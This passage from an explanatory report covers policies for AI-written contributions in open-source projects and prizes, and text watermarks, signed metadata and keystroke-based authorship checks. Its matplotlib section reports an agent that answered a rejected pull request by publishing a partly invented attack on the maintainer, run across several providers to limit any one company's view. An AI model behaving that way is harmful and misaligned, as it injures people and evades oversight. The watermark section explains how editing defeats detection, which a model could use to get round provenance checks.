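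LPAR objects that nobody will later be able to tell which defects came from AI. The loss is real but smaller than it seems if most AI-assisted commits had no tag anyway. LPAR also warns that unlabelled AI code will make the kernel's licence unenforceable in the United States. This overstates the risk, since copyright still protects the parts people wrote, although a developer who sues over recent code may have to show which parts those are.

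### Removing the reward

The project behind the data transfer tool curl used to pay people who found security flaws. Its maintainers investigate security reports before other work, so a convincing fake takes time from their other work. Yang and colleagues report that the project ended the payments because the payments encouraged people to invent problems.

Ending rewards for reports of flaws in curl removes the financial incentive to send AI-written ones, and the project doesn't need to know which reports AI wrote. Suppose, for illustration, that a valid report earns $500 and an AI-written one costs $1 to produce. Sending AI-written reports is then profitable if more than one in 500 succeeds, even though somebody has to investigate all the others. But without rewards, honest researchers lose their payment too, and some may stop looking for flaws.

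The maintainers still tell people to verify a problem and write the report themselves, and they immediately ban anyone who reports a made-up problem. They can often find out that a vulnerability doesn't exist by trying to reproduce it, which is much easier than proving who wrote the report.

### What 67 projects do

Yang and colleagues studied the written rules of 67 open-source projects and communities as of February 2026, before Godot's announcement. They classed 40 as accepting AI under conditions such as disclosure or human accountability. Another 14 mainly prohibited it, and 13 relied on ordinary quality standards that apply whether or not someone used AI. Of the 67, 23 showed signs of more than one approach.

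The researchers also identified 12 strategies. The last column of the table, which is not from the study, shows whether maintainers could enforce each strategy without knowing if a contributor used AI.

| Strategy | Example | Enforceable without knowing about AI use? |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude AI work | QEMU declines code it believes came from AI | No |
| Require disclosure | Spec Kit wants all AI assistance declared | No |
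| Make contributors check licensing | mpv's contributors take responsibility for it | Mostly |
| Hold a person accountable | CloudNativePG won't accept "The AI generated it" as an answer | Yes |
| Require evidence | Kornia asks for test logs | Yes |
| Instruct AI tools | JabRef tells agents not to write entire pull requests | No |
| Limit the scope of changes | PyTorch requires a related issue first | Yes |
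| Limit the queue | Jaeger caps newcomers' open pull requests | Yes |
| Close, block or ban | pandas may ban repeat offenders | Depends on the rule broken |
| Protect security reports | llama.cpp requires a working demonstration | Yes |
| Change where or whether people can submit | tldraw closes all outside pull requests | Yes |
| Remove rewards | curl ended its payments | Yes |

Among prohibitionist projects, 93% excluded some kind of AI work. So did 43% of the projects that accept AI under conditions, though these often excluded only fully generated pull requests or unverified security reports. Half of the projects with conditions required evidence such as test results, compared with 31% of the quality-first group. Disclosure was also widespread, but removing rewards was one of the rarest strategies.

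The researchers started with the 800 most popular GitHub repositories, found 37 with explicit AI rules, and then followed links to 30 more, so these figures don't show how common the strategies are across open source.

### The matplotlib agent

In February 2026, an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a pull request to matplotlib, the plotting library, under the account name crabby-rathbun. Willison (2026) reports that the project had labelled the task, a possible small speed improvement, a "Good first issue". Matplotlib keeps such easy tasks open for new programmers to learn on.

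Matplotlib required a human in the loop who could show that they understood the change, according to Scott Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, recognised a submission as an agent's and closed it, which was routine by then.

The agent then researched Shambaugh's contributions and published a blog post of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice, hypocrisy and insecurity. It invented some of the details. It linked to the post in the pull request discussion and later posted an apology. Shambaugh reconstructed the agent's GitHub activity and found that it had published the post eight hours into 59 hours of almost continuous work. The agent kept sending code to other projects.

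The agent's operator eventually contacted Shambaugh anonymously and described it as a "social experiment". The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software for agents that work with little supervision, and had its own accounts. The operator switched between models from several companies, so no one company could see everything the agent did. A file describing the agent's personality included the phrase "scientific programming God" and an instruction not to back down.

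The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. When the agent reported comments on its work, the operator usually told it to reply without asking. After the attack, the operator's only correction was "you should act more professional", and the agent ran for six more days. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without instructions or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. The operator's account cannot be verified, but the long hours and the speed of the research make it unlikely that a person was pretending to be an agent.

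Matplotlib's rule kept the code out, but the agent was easy to recognise because its profile and blog presented it as an AI agent. An operator who wanted to hide this would have left fewer clues.

The case gives much less reason to think penalties work. The post could damage Shambaugh's reputation, while the operator risked only a replaceable account. The account went inactive after the operator came forward and Shambaugh asked them to shut the agent down. If the operator had stayed silent, matplotlib would have had nobody to hold responsible, and the same software could have returned under another name. Shambaugh wants rules that make operators traceable and liable, and that require platforms to enforce this. A profession can enforce its exam rules because it knows who its candidates are. Actuarial Review's *the stem hero at the front lines of the ai revolution* suggests that actuaries would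 quickly identify and discipline anyone who used agents to take their professional exams.

Godot's newcomer limit probably wouldn't have stopped this pull request, because it was a small change. Ghostty's system would have closed it automatically, so no maintainer would have had to reject the code. But someone would still have had to refuse to vouch for the agent, and it could have attacked that person instead.

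### What the limits achieve and what newcomers pay

There is little evidence on whether these rules work. Yang and colleagues didn't test this, or whether projects apply the rules consistently, and Godot announced its policy without setting a target for shorter queues or reviews. The available figures mostly concern disclosure. SpecStory's *Mitchell Hashimoto on the AI-Assisted Future of Open Source* reports that about half of Ghostty's pull requests declared AI use within weeks of the project requiring it, compared with 10% of commits in Linux. Nobody knows how many contributors to either project used AI, so these figures don't show which rule people obeyed more often.

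A better test would record the number of pull requests, the share accepted, the time to first review and the number of newcomers who return, before and after a policy took effect. It would also need a comparison with similar projects that didn't change their rules. A shorter queue alone would prove little, because any project can shorten its queue by closing pull requests automatically.

An invented example shows what such a test should measure. Suppose newcomers send a project 100 pull requests a month, each of which takes an hour to review, and 20 are worth merging. The project then introduces vouching. Each month it gets 100 requests to be vouched for, which take three minutes each to read, and approves 30. Of the 30 pull requests that follow, 14 are worth merging. Maintainers now spend 35 hours a month instead of 100, but the project loses six good contributions and perhaps six people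 who would have contributed again.

Whether that is worthwhile depends partly on how maintainers spend the other 65 hours. If they spend some of them teaching the newcomers they admitted, the project may end up with more regular contributors than before. Without limits, exhausted reviewers can also be harsh with newcomers, and a beginner's own bad code can now look like something a chatbot produced in a minute. Hashimoto recalls a contributor who left after harsh feedback on a poor pull request, and thinks the response would have been more patient ten years ago.

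The burden on newcomers varies greatly. Godot's limit lets them start with bug fixes and documentation, but they have to ask before attempting anything large. That is a mild burden for someone who plans to keep contributing, but a bigger one for a programmer who needs one feature and won't return. Zig's ban on AI translation mainly affects people who aren't comfortable in English. They may write in their own language, but then have to trust each reader's translation tool. tldraw closed all outside pull requests, so newcomers can't submit changes at all.

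Projects that judge only quality avoid most of these problems. Oh My Zsh is a set of command-line extensions whose maintainers write, "We're not interested in policing tooling. We're interested in accountability." They don't have to investigate who wrote the code, but they still have to read enough of each pull request to judge it.

Linux kernel developers are trying to reduce the work of reviewing patches. Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, reports that they run several leading AI models on each patch, partly to filter out false findings. If this works, reviewers will have less need to keep newcomers out. It wouldn't meet the needs of Zig's maintainers, who review code partly to train future colleagues.

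Cheaper AI also makes some contributions less valuable. Willison asks why a maintainer should review and discuss a pull request that a language model mostly wrote, when they could give the same problem to their own model. Contributors have a good answer if they have tested the fix on unusual hardware or understand the bug better than the maintainers do, but not if they only passed the bug report to an agent.

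## What verifiable provenance would require

Limiting who may submit saves reviewers' time, but a maintainer still doesn't know who wrote the code that gets through. To enforce a strict human-authorship requirement against someone who hides AI use, an organiser needs evidence, which a third party can check, that a person composed this particular work. That statement combines five claims, and some can be true while others are false.

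| Claim | Meaning | How it could be false |
|---|---|---|
| Present | A real person was there during the work | An agent did everything through a person's account |
| Inputs | That person typed the keys, drew the lines or pressed the shutter | Software typed while the person watched |
| File | Those inputs produced the submitted file | The person recorded themselves writing one story and submitted another |
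| Unaltered | Nobody changed the record afterwards | Someone deleted the minute in which 2,000 words appeared at once |
| Not copied | The words didn't come from an AI | The person typed out a chatbot's story from a phone |

Cryptography can help a lot with the "file" and "unaltered" claims, because it lets a checker test whether a record matches a file and whether either has changed. Showing that a person was present and made the inputs takes special hardware or a witness. The "not copied" claim is the hardest to support because it concerns everything outside the record, including the phone on the writer's desk. Even if all five claims are true, a chatbot may still have supplied the plot.

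### How a text watermark works

AI companies can also mark their own output. A language model often has several good choices for the next word. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence beginning "The weather today was cold and", which could continue with "overcast" or "grey". Normally a random number determines the choice, but with a watermark, a secret key and the few preceding words determine it. Readers don't notice the watermark, but anyone with the key can check whether the word choices match the key.

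In a simple version, the program splits the vocabulary into a favoured half and an unfavoured half before each word, using the key combined with the two preceding words. The model then picks favoured words somewhat more often when several words would fit. To test a text later, a checker uses the key to recreate every split and counts the favoured words.

Someone writing without the key will use favoured words about half the time. For a text of N words, G of them favoured, the checker calculates

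z = (G − N/2) / √(N/4)

which measures how far the count is above what chance would produce. If 130 of 200 words are favoured, z is 30/√50, or about 4.2. Human writing would score that high less than once in 50,000 tries. A false positive rate of 1% requires a threshold of only about 2.3.

Claude's watermark is a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. It changes only the source of the randomness used to choose words and doesn't permanently favour "grey" over "overcast". But the checker still has to add up many small coincidences to detect it.

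Editing weakens the signal quickly. Suppose someone changes a quarter of the 200 words at random. A choice still fits the key only if the word and the two before it are unchanged, which happens about 42% of the time (0.75³). The surplus of 30 favoured words shrinks to about 13, and z falls to 1.8, below the threshold. OpenAI's watermark weakens similarly. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that OpenAI can catch about 80% of 200-token passages at a 1% false positive target, but only 17% after a quarter of the words change.

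Those passages are only about 150 words long, but a literary prize judges whole stories. In the simple version, a 3,000-word story with 65% favoured words has a z-score of about 16, and the same amount of editing lowers it only to about 7. A watermark could therefore survive quite thorough revision of a long text, though it won't survive a complete rewrite. InfoQ (2026) reports that watermark-removal tools appeared within hours of one rollout.

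Schnell explains that watermarks can outperform ordinary detectors because they deliberately reduce the overlap between human and AI writing.

### What a watermark can't settle

A watermark shows that a model chose many of the words, but not what the person contributed. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) notes that a press officer who has Claude tidy or translate a human draft could end up with a marked document. According to Anthropic, light proofreading may leave too few of Claude's words for the watermark to be detected, but a translation carries a full watermark because Claude chose every word. Anthropic can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited, so a prize that allows AI editing but bans AI writing would still have to investigate how a marked entry was written.

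Most organisers can't run the test themselves either, because it requires the company's key. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes a private preview for groups such as regulators, news media, researchers and educational organisations, so a literary prize might not qualify. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes giving researchers access first. Each company has its own key, so an organiser would have to ask all of them about every text.

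In *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, a study for the European Commission, Puccetti (2026) proposes a central service that would send a text to every participating company's detector. Puccetti also found that no single marking method meets all the EU's requirements. If a mark survives editing, someone can rewrite a harmless AI text to say something malicious, and the AI company will still appear to be its source. Signed metadata is much harder to forge but easy to remove.

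An organiser can't conclude anything from a missing mark, because an operator can run an open-weight model and leave the watermark out. Commercial models don't mark everything either. Sharma (2026) reports in *ChatGPT users, your AI-written text will soon carry a hidden watermark* that OpenAI is introducing its watermark first for ChatGPT users in the EU, while API customers elsewhere can opt in. A story generated with ChatGPT in Toronto may therefore have no mark. Some older Claude models may also fail to mark text reliably when a developer changes certain settings.

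### Signed metadata

C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, is an open standard for attaching a signed history to a file. When a program creates or edits a picture, it writes a short statement of what it did and computes a hash, a kind of fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the picture. It then signs both with a secret key. Anyone can recompute the hash, verify the signature and look up who issued the key's certificate. A program that later edits the picture can add its own signed statement that refers to the earlier one.

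This is good evidence that the file hasn't changed since the last signature, but the signed history can still be false or incomplete. *Witnessd* (2026) gives the example of a writer, Alice, who generates a text with AI, invents a series of drafts and signs each one. Her signatures are all valid, but they prove only that she had the key and vouched for the drafts.

The metadata is also easy to lose. A screenshot or format change can remove it, and text pasted into a submission form carries none. The coalition had more than 6,000 members and affiliates by early 2026, but The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide* describes adoption as uneven. *Rethinking Visual Provenance* (2026) notes that someone can copy a marked component into a different picture. A contest might then find a genuine AI mark on one small part of an otherwise human work.

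### What the law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable way, as far as this is technically feasible. California's AI Transparency Act, which applies to services with more than a million monthly users, imposes similar duties for images, video and audio, but not text (Morgan Lewis, 2026).

| Date | Where | What takes effect |
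|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | EU | New AI systems must mark their output |
| 2 August 2026 | California | Large providers must embed a hidden mark, let users add a visible one and offer a free detection tool |
| 2 December 2026 | EU | The grace period for older systems ends |
| 1 January 2027 | California | Large online platforms must check content for provenance data |
| 1 January 2028 | California | New models of cameras and recorders must let users embed a hidden record of origin |

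The EU duty is therefore fully in force. Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Companies can show compliance by following a voluntary code, the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, dated 10 June 2026. According to Faegre Drinker, the Commission has since confirmed that the code is adequate. CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the providers that signed.

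The exceptions to the EU AI Act's marking duty cover much of the work that enforcers of human-authorship requirements have to judge. According to Reed Smith, the final guidelines of July 2026 exclude source code, translations and short outputs. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports a threshold of 200 tokens for short outputs, so a company needn't mark a sonnet. Code is also hard to watermark, because a model has few free choices in it outside the comments.

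These marking duties also fall on AI companies, not on authors. A separate EU labelling rule applies to people and organisations that use AI, but for text it covers only writing that informs the public on matters of public interest. Someone who enters an AI-written short story in a contest may break the contest's rules without breaking Article 50.

California's later deadlines could help photography contests more. National Law Review notes that the law covers makers of devices with built-in cameras, microphones or voice recorders, so it should apply to phones. But BillSponsor's *California Assembly Bill 853* describes the embedded record as optional for the user, so a contest still couldn't treat a photograph without one as suspicious.

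### Recording the work as it happens

A writer can keep a record of composing the work, as an alternative to marking AI output. The simplest record is the edit history that an online word processor stores automatically. It shows when text appeared, whether it arrived in one block, and what the writer later changed. Because the service keeps the record, a writer can't easily backdate it. But software can type a prepared text slowly enough to leave a believable history.

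A keystroke record adds the timing of every key press. It may also show pauses, false starts and corrections that a normal edit history leaves out. But the writer may control the computer that makes the recording. *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation* (2026) calls this problem "trust inversion", because the person supplying the evidence also has a motive to fake it.

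One design saves the writing record as a series of linked checkpoints. Each contains typing data and the result of a slow calculation that more computers can't speed up. Changing one checkpoint would mean recalculating all the later ones, and faking ten hours of writing would take about ten hours of computing. That delay would discourage a student with a deadline tomorrow, but an operator can leave an agent running overnight.

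Secure hardware can make the recording harder to fake. A protected chip signs a statement that unmodified software recorded the keystrokes and that they came from a physical keyboard. This supports the "inputs", "file" and "unaltered" claims, although security researchers have broken many protected chips. The signed statement doesn't show who was typing or what was on a nearby screen.

Signing cameras use the same idea. They sign each picture as they take it, so a contest can check that an original file came from a particular camera, which an ordinary raw file can't prove. People have sometimes exploited flaws to get signatures on pictures the cameras hadn't taken. To expose a photograph of an AI image on a screen, the camera would also have to record something such as depth, which would reveal the flat surface.

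Supervised writing deals with more of these problems. The supervisor checks the writer's identity, provides a computer without internet access and watches them write. Cheats sometimes get hidden devices or impersonators past exam supervisors, but that is far harder than retyping a chatbot's story at home.

### Telling composing from copying

People writing their own sentences tend to pause before the difficult parts, whereas the speed of someone copying text depends more on typing skill. Researchers have tried to use this difference to test whether a text was copied.

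In *Detecting LLM-Assisted Academic Dishonesty using Keystroke Dynamics* (2025), Mehta, Kumar and colleagues had students answer questions first on their own and then with ChatGPT. One group of 34 students typed out ChatGPT's answers word for word, and another group of 90 reworded them. Nobody could paste text. The detectors used keystroke timing, corrections and some features of the writing.

When students copied AI text word for word, one detector misclassified 4% of one kind of writing, human or AI, and 12% of the other. The study defines its two error rates inconsistently, so it isn't clear which figure is the share of human writing wrongly flagged as AI. When students reworded the AI text, the detector with the best overall score misclassified about 17% of the human writing and about 17% of the AI writing.

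Suppose the judges of a prize ran that detector on a shortlist of 25 stories, one of which was AI text that the writer had reworded. The detector would probably catch that writer, but it would also flag about four of the 24 honest ones. The judges could use the flags to decide whom to question, but a flag alone wouldn't be enough to disqualify anyone.

The detectors also performed poorly on unfamiliar data. One was trained on two older collections of typing and then tested on the students. It misclassified 95% of one kind of writing and 1% of the other, so it gave nearly everyone the same label. The organizers of a prize whose entrants write fiction in dozens of countries couldn't assume that a detector trained on student answers would work.

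Mehta and colleagues then tested forged records that combined new text with timings taken from earlier typing. Two of their three detectors accepted more than 93% of the forgeries, while the third caught them all. After training on similar examples, the first two also caught every forgery. The researchers warn that this doesn't show the detectors would catch other kinds of forgery.

In *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification* (2026), David Condrey of the company Writerslogic used records from 4,971 writers. Condrey reports an AUROC of 0.83 against both simple copying and deliberate forgery, which is well above guessing but much too low to decide a case.

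Condrey also measured the correlation between how difficult the text was and how long the writer paused before typing it. The correlation was 0.35 to 0.55 for composing and below 0.15 for copying. However, the two ranges come from different typing datasets, so differences between the people and their tasks may explain part of the gap.

Neither study tested someone who gets a plot from a chatbot and then writes the story in their own words. That person would be composing the sentences, so their typing might look normal.

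### Identifying the submitter

A personhood credential shows that a real and distinct person holds an account. An issuer checks someone once, perhaps using a passport or an iris scan, and gives them a single digital credential. The holder can then prove to a website that they have a valid credential without revealing their name. The site receives a code that stays the same on every visit but can't be matched with the person's code on another site.

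This would help an organiser who limits each person to three entries, because an operator with a hundred accounts would need a hundred people's credentials. It could also stop a banned contributor from returning under a new name and asking someone else to vouch for them.

But people can lend or sell their credentials, or give them to an agent. Even someone who uses their own credential may submit a story that AI wrote, because the credential doesn't show who wrote the manuscript.

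Certification marks usually depend on the author's word. The Authors Guild, a US writers' organisation, launched its Human Authored certification in 2025. Authors declare that a person wrote the text of their book, though they may use AI for minor tasks such as checking spelling and grammar. They can then put a trademarked logo on the book, and readers can look up the certification in a public register.

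The Guild doesn't watch anyone write. The mark makes an author's promise of human authorship public, and the trademark lets the Guild act if the promise turns out to be false. That may matter to an author with a reputation to protect, but it is a formality for an operator publishing under invented names.

### The schemes compared

The table shows what each scheme can support when it works as intended.

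| Scheme | Present | Inputs | File | Unaltered | Not copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI text watermark | No | No | No | No | A mark is evidence against it; a missing mark is no evidence |
| C2PA record from an editing program | No | No | Partly: records the program's edits | Yes, since signing | No |
| Signing camera | No | Partly: shows the sensor recorded the picture | Yes | Yes, since signing | No |
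| Edit history kept by a service | No | Partly | Yes | Yes, if the service is trustworthy | No |
| Keystroke record | Weakly | Partly | Yes | Only if the writer can't tamper with it | Weakly |
| Secure hardware | No | Mostly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Supervised writing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| Personhood credential | No: shows only that a person holds the account | No | No | No | No |
| Human Authored mark | Author's word | Author's word | Author's word | No | Author's word |

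Supervised writing is the only scheme that supports all five claims well, and only for text written in the room. A prize could have entrants write their entries under supervision, as in an exam, but judges would then be comparing what people can write in an afternoon instead of stories that take months.

An organiser could make the first four claims fairly convincing by combining a personhood credential, secure hardware and a keystroke record, though this would be expensive. A participant could still retype AI-generated text from a phone on the desk.

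### A design for a prize with 7,800 entries

A prize the size of the Commonwealth's can't supervise 7,800 people, but it can check more closely as fewer entries remain. It could require a signed declaration from every entrant, drafts from 25 shortlisted writers, and attendance at a supervised session from five finalists, and explain these requirements in the rules before anyone enters.

The declaration names the person responsible and includes a direct question about AI use. Entrants also agree to supply evidence and answer questions if shortlisted.

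The prize asks all 25 shortlisted writers for evidence before it announces a winner, rather than waiting for a public accusation. Writers send whatever they have, such as an edit history, photographed notebooks or correspondence with an editor. Anyone without drafts has a conversation with two readers instead.

Each finalist goes to a local library or university and spends two hours writing a new scene for the submitted story, perhaps from another character's point of view. Two readers then discuss both texts with the finalist. Like any interview, the session tests ability but doesn't prove who wrote the submitted story. Someone who composes slowly may do badly under supervision, so a weak scene should lead to more questions, not automatic disqualification.

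The hours below are assumptions, except for the number of entries. They include preparation and allow for ten shortlisted writers who have no drafts.

| Stage | People | Staff hours each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | 7,800 | Automatic, plus queries | 20 |
| Drafts and notes | 25 | 3 | 75 |
| Conversation in place of drafts | 10 | 3 | 30 |
| Supervised session and interview | 5 | 10 | 50 |
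| One disputed case | 1 | 25 | 25 |
| **Total** | | | **200** |

At $50 an hour, the staff time costs $10,000. Adding $300 per finalist for a room and local expenses brings the total to $11,500, or about $1.50 per entry. Spending three hours on every entrant's drafts would instead take 23,400 hours and cost nearly $1.2 million.

If AI wrote 5% of the entries, as in the earlier example, one or two of the 390 AI stories will reach the shortlist, unless the judges prefer or dislike AI prose. The other 388 or so are subject only to the declaration. They won't win, but the judges still have to read them, so the design does little to help a prize whose main problem is the number of submissions.

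Without any checks, the chance of an AI-written winner would be 5%. If the drafts exposed half of the AI users who reached that stage, the final session exposed half of those who remained, and every honest writer passed, the chance would fall to about 1.3%. If AI prose made up 20% of the shortlist because judges preferred it, the same checks would reduce the chance from 20% to about 6%.

These detection rates are guesses, and they would be far lower for a skilled writer who used AI and prepared good drafts. The design would also miss ideas borrowed from a chatbot, unless the writer mentioned them.

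It would do much better against an agent that enters 100 stories under invented names. If one reaches the final, somebody has to turn up, prove their identity and write. The operator could hire an accomplice, but the accomplice would have to write well, know the story and risk exposure. Entering another story would still take almost no effort, but winning with one would be much harder.

### Who bears the burden

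Every extra record also exposes something about the writer. A full edit history includes sentences the writer deleted for good reasons, perhaps about real people. Keystroke timing can identify someone even without the text. Mehta and colleagues cite earlier research in which about 100 key presses were enough to pick one person out of 1,000. Condrey proposes rounding the times to the nearest five milliseconds, which should obscure a person's typing habits more than the longer pauses while thinking. The estimate of how much privacy this would protect comes from a model, not from a test on people.

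A prize needs far less data than a surveillance system. Readers could look at a writer's drafts during a shared video call without keeping copies. Once the appeals period ended, the organizers could delete any files they had kept.

Typing tests would exclude or misjudge many honest writers. Someone who dictates produces no keystrokes while composing. Condrey notes that motor impairments can make pauses longer and less regular, and that the timing partly reflects the device for people who use eye-tracking or switches. Screen readers also change how people move through a text. Phones produce different timings from desktop keyboards, and so do the input methods for writing systems such as Japanese. A threshold developed on American student essays wouldn't be very reliable for any of these writers.

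Second-language writers may pause to find words even while copying, which could make copying look more like composing. The test would then miss cheating rather than accuse an honest writer.

Equipment requirements can exclude people too. A writer who drafts in a notebook and types up the story on a borrowed computer has no edit history or secure keyboard. A photographer may not be able to afford a new signing camera. Personhood credentials could exclude people who have no passport or don't want to give an issuer their biometric data.

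A prize can avoid some of this by letting writers choose their evidence. Someone who dictates could supply audio recordings, and someone who writes by hand could bring the notebook. A disabled finalist should be able to use their normal equipment and have extra time, even though the supervisor may have to learn how an unfamiliar device works. If a finalist can't travel, the organiser could send a supervisor or arrange a video interview. Video is weaker evidence because the finalist could be reading answers from a screen outside the picture, so the organiser would have to accept a somewhat higher risk of cheating to keep the prize open to them.
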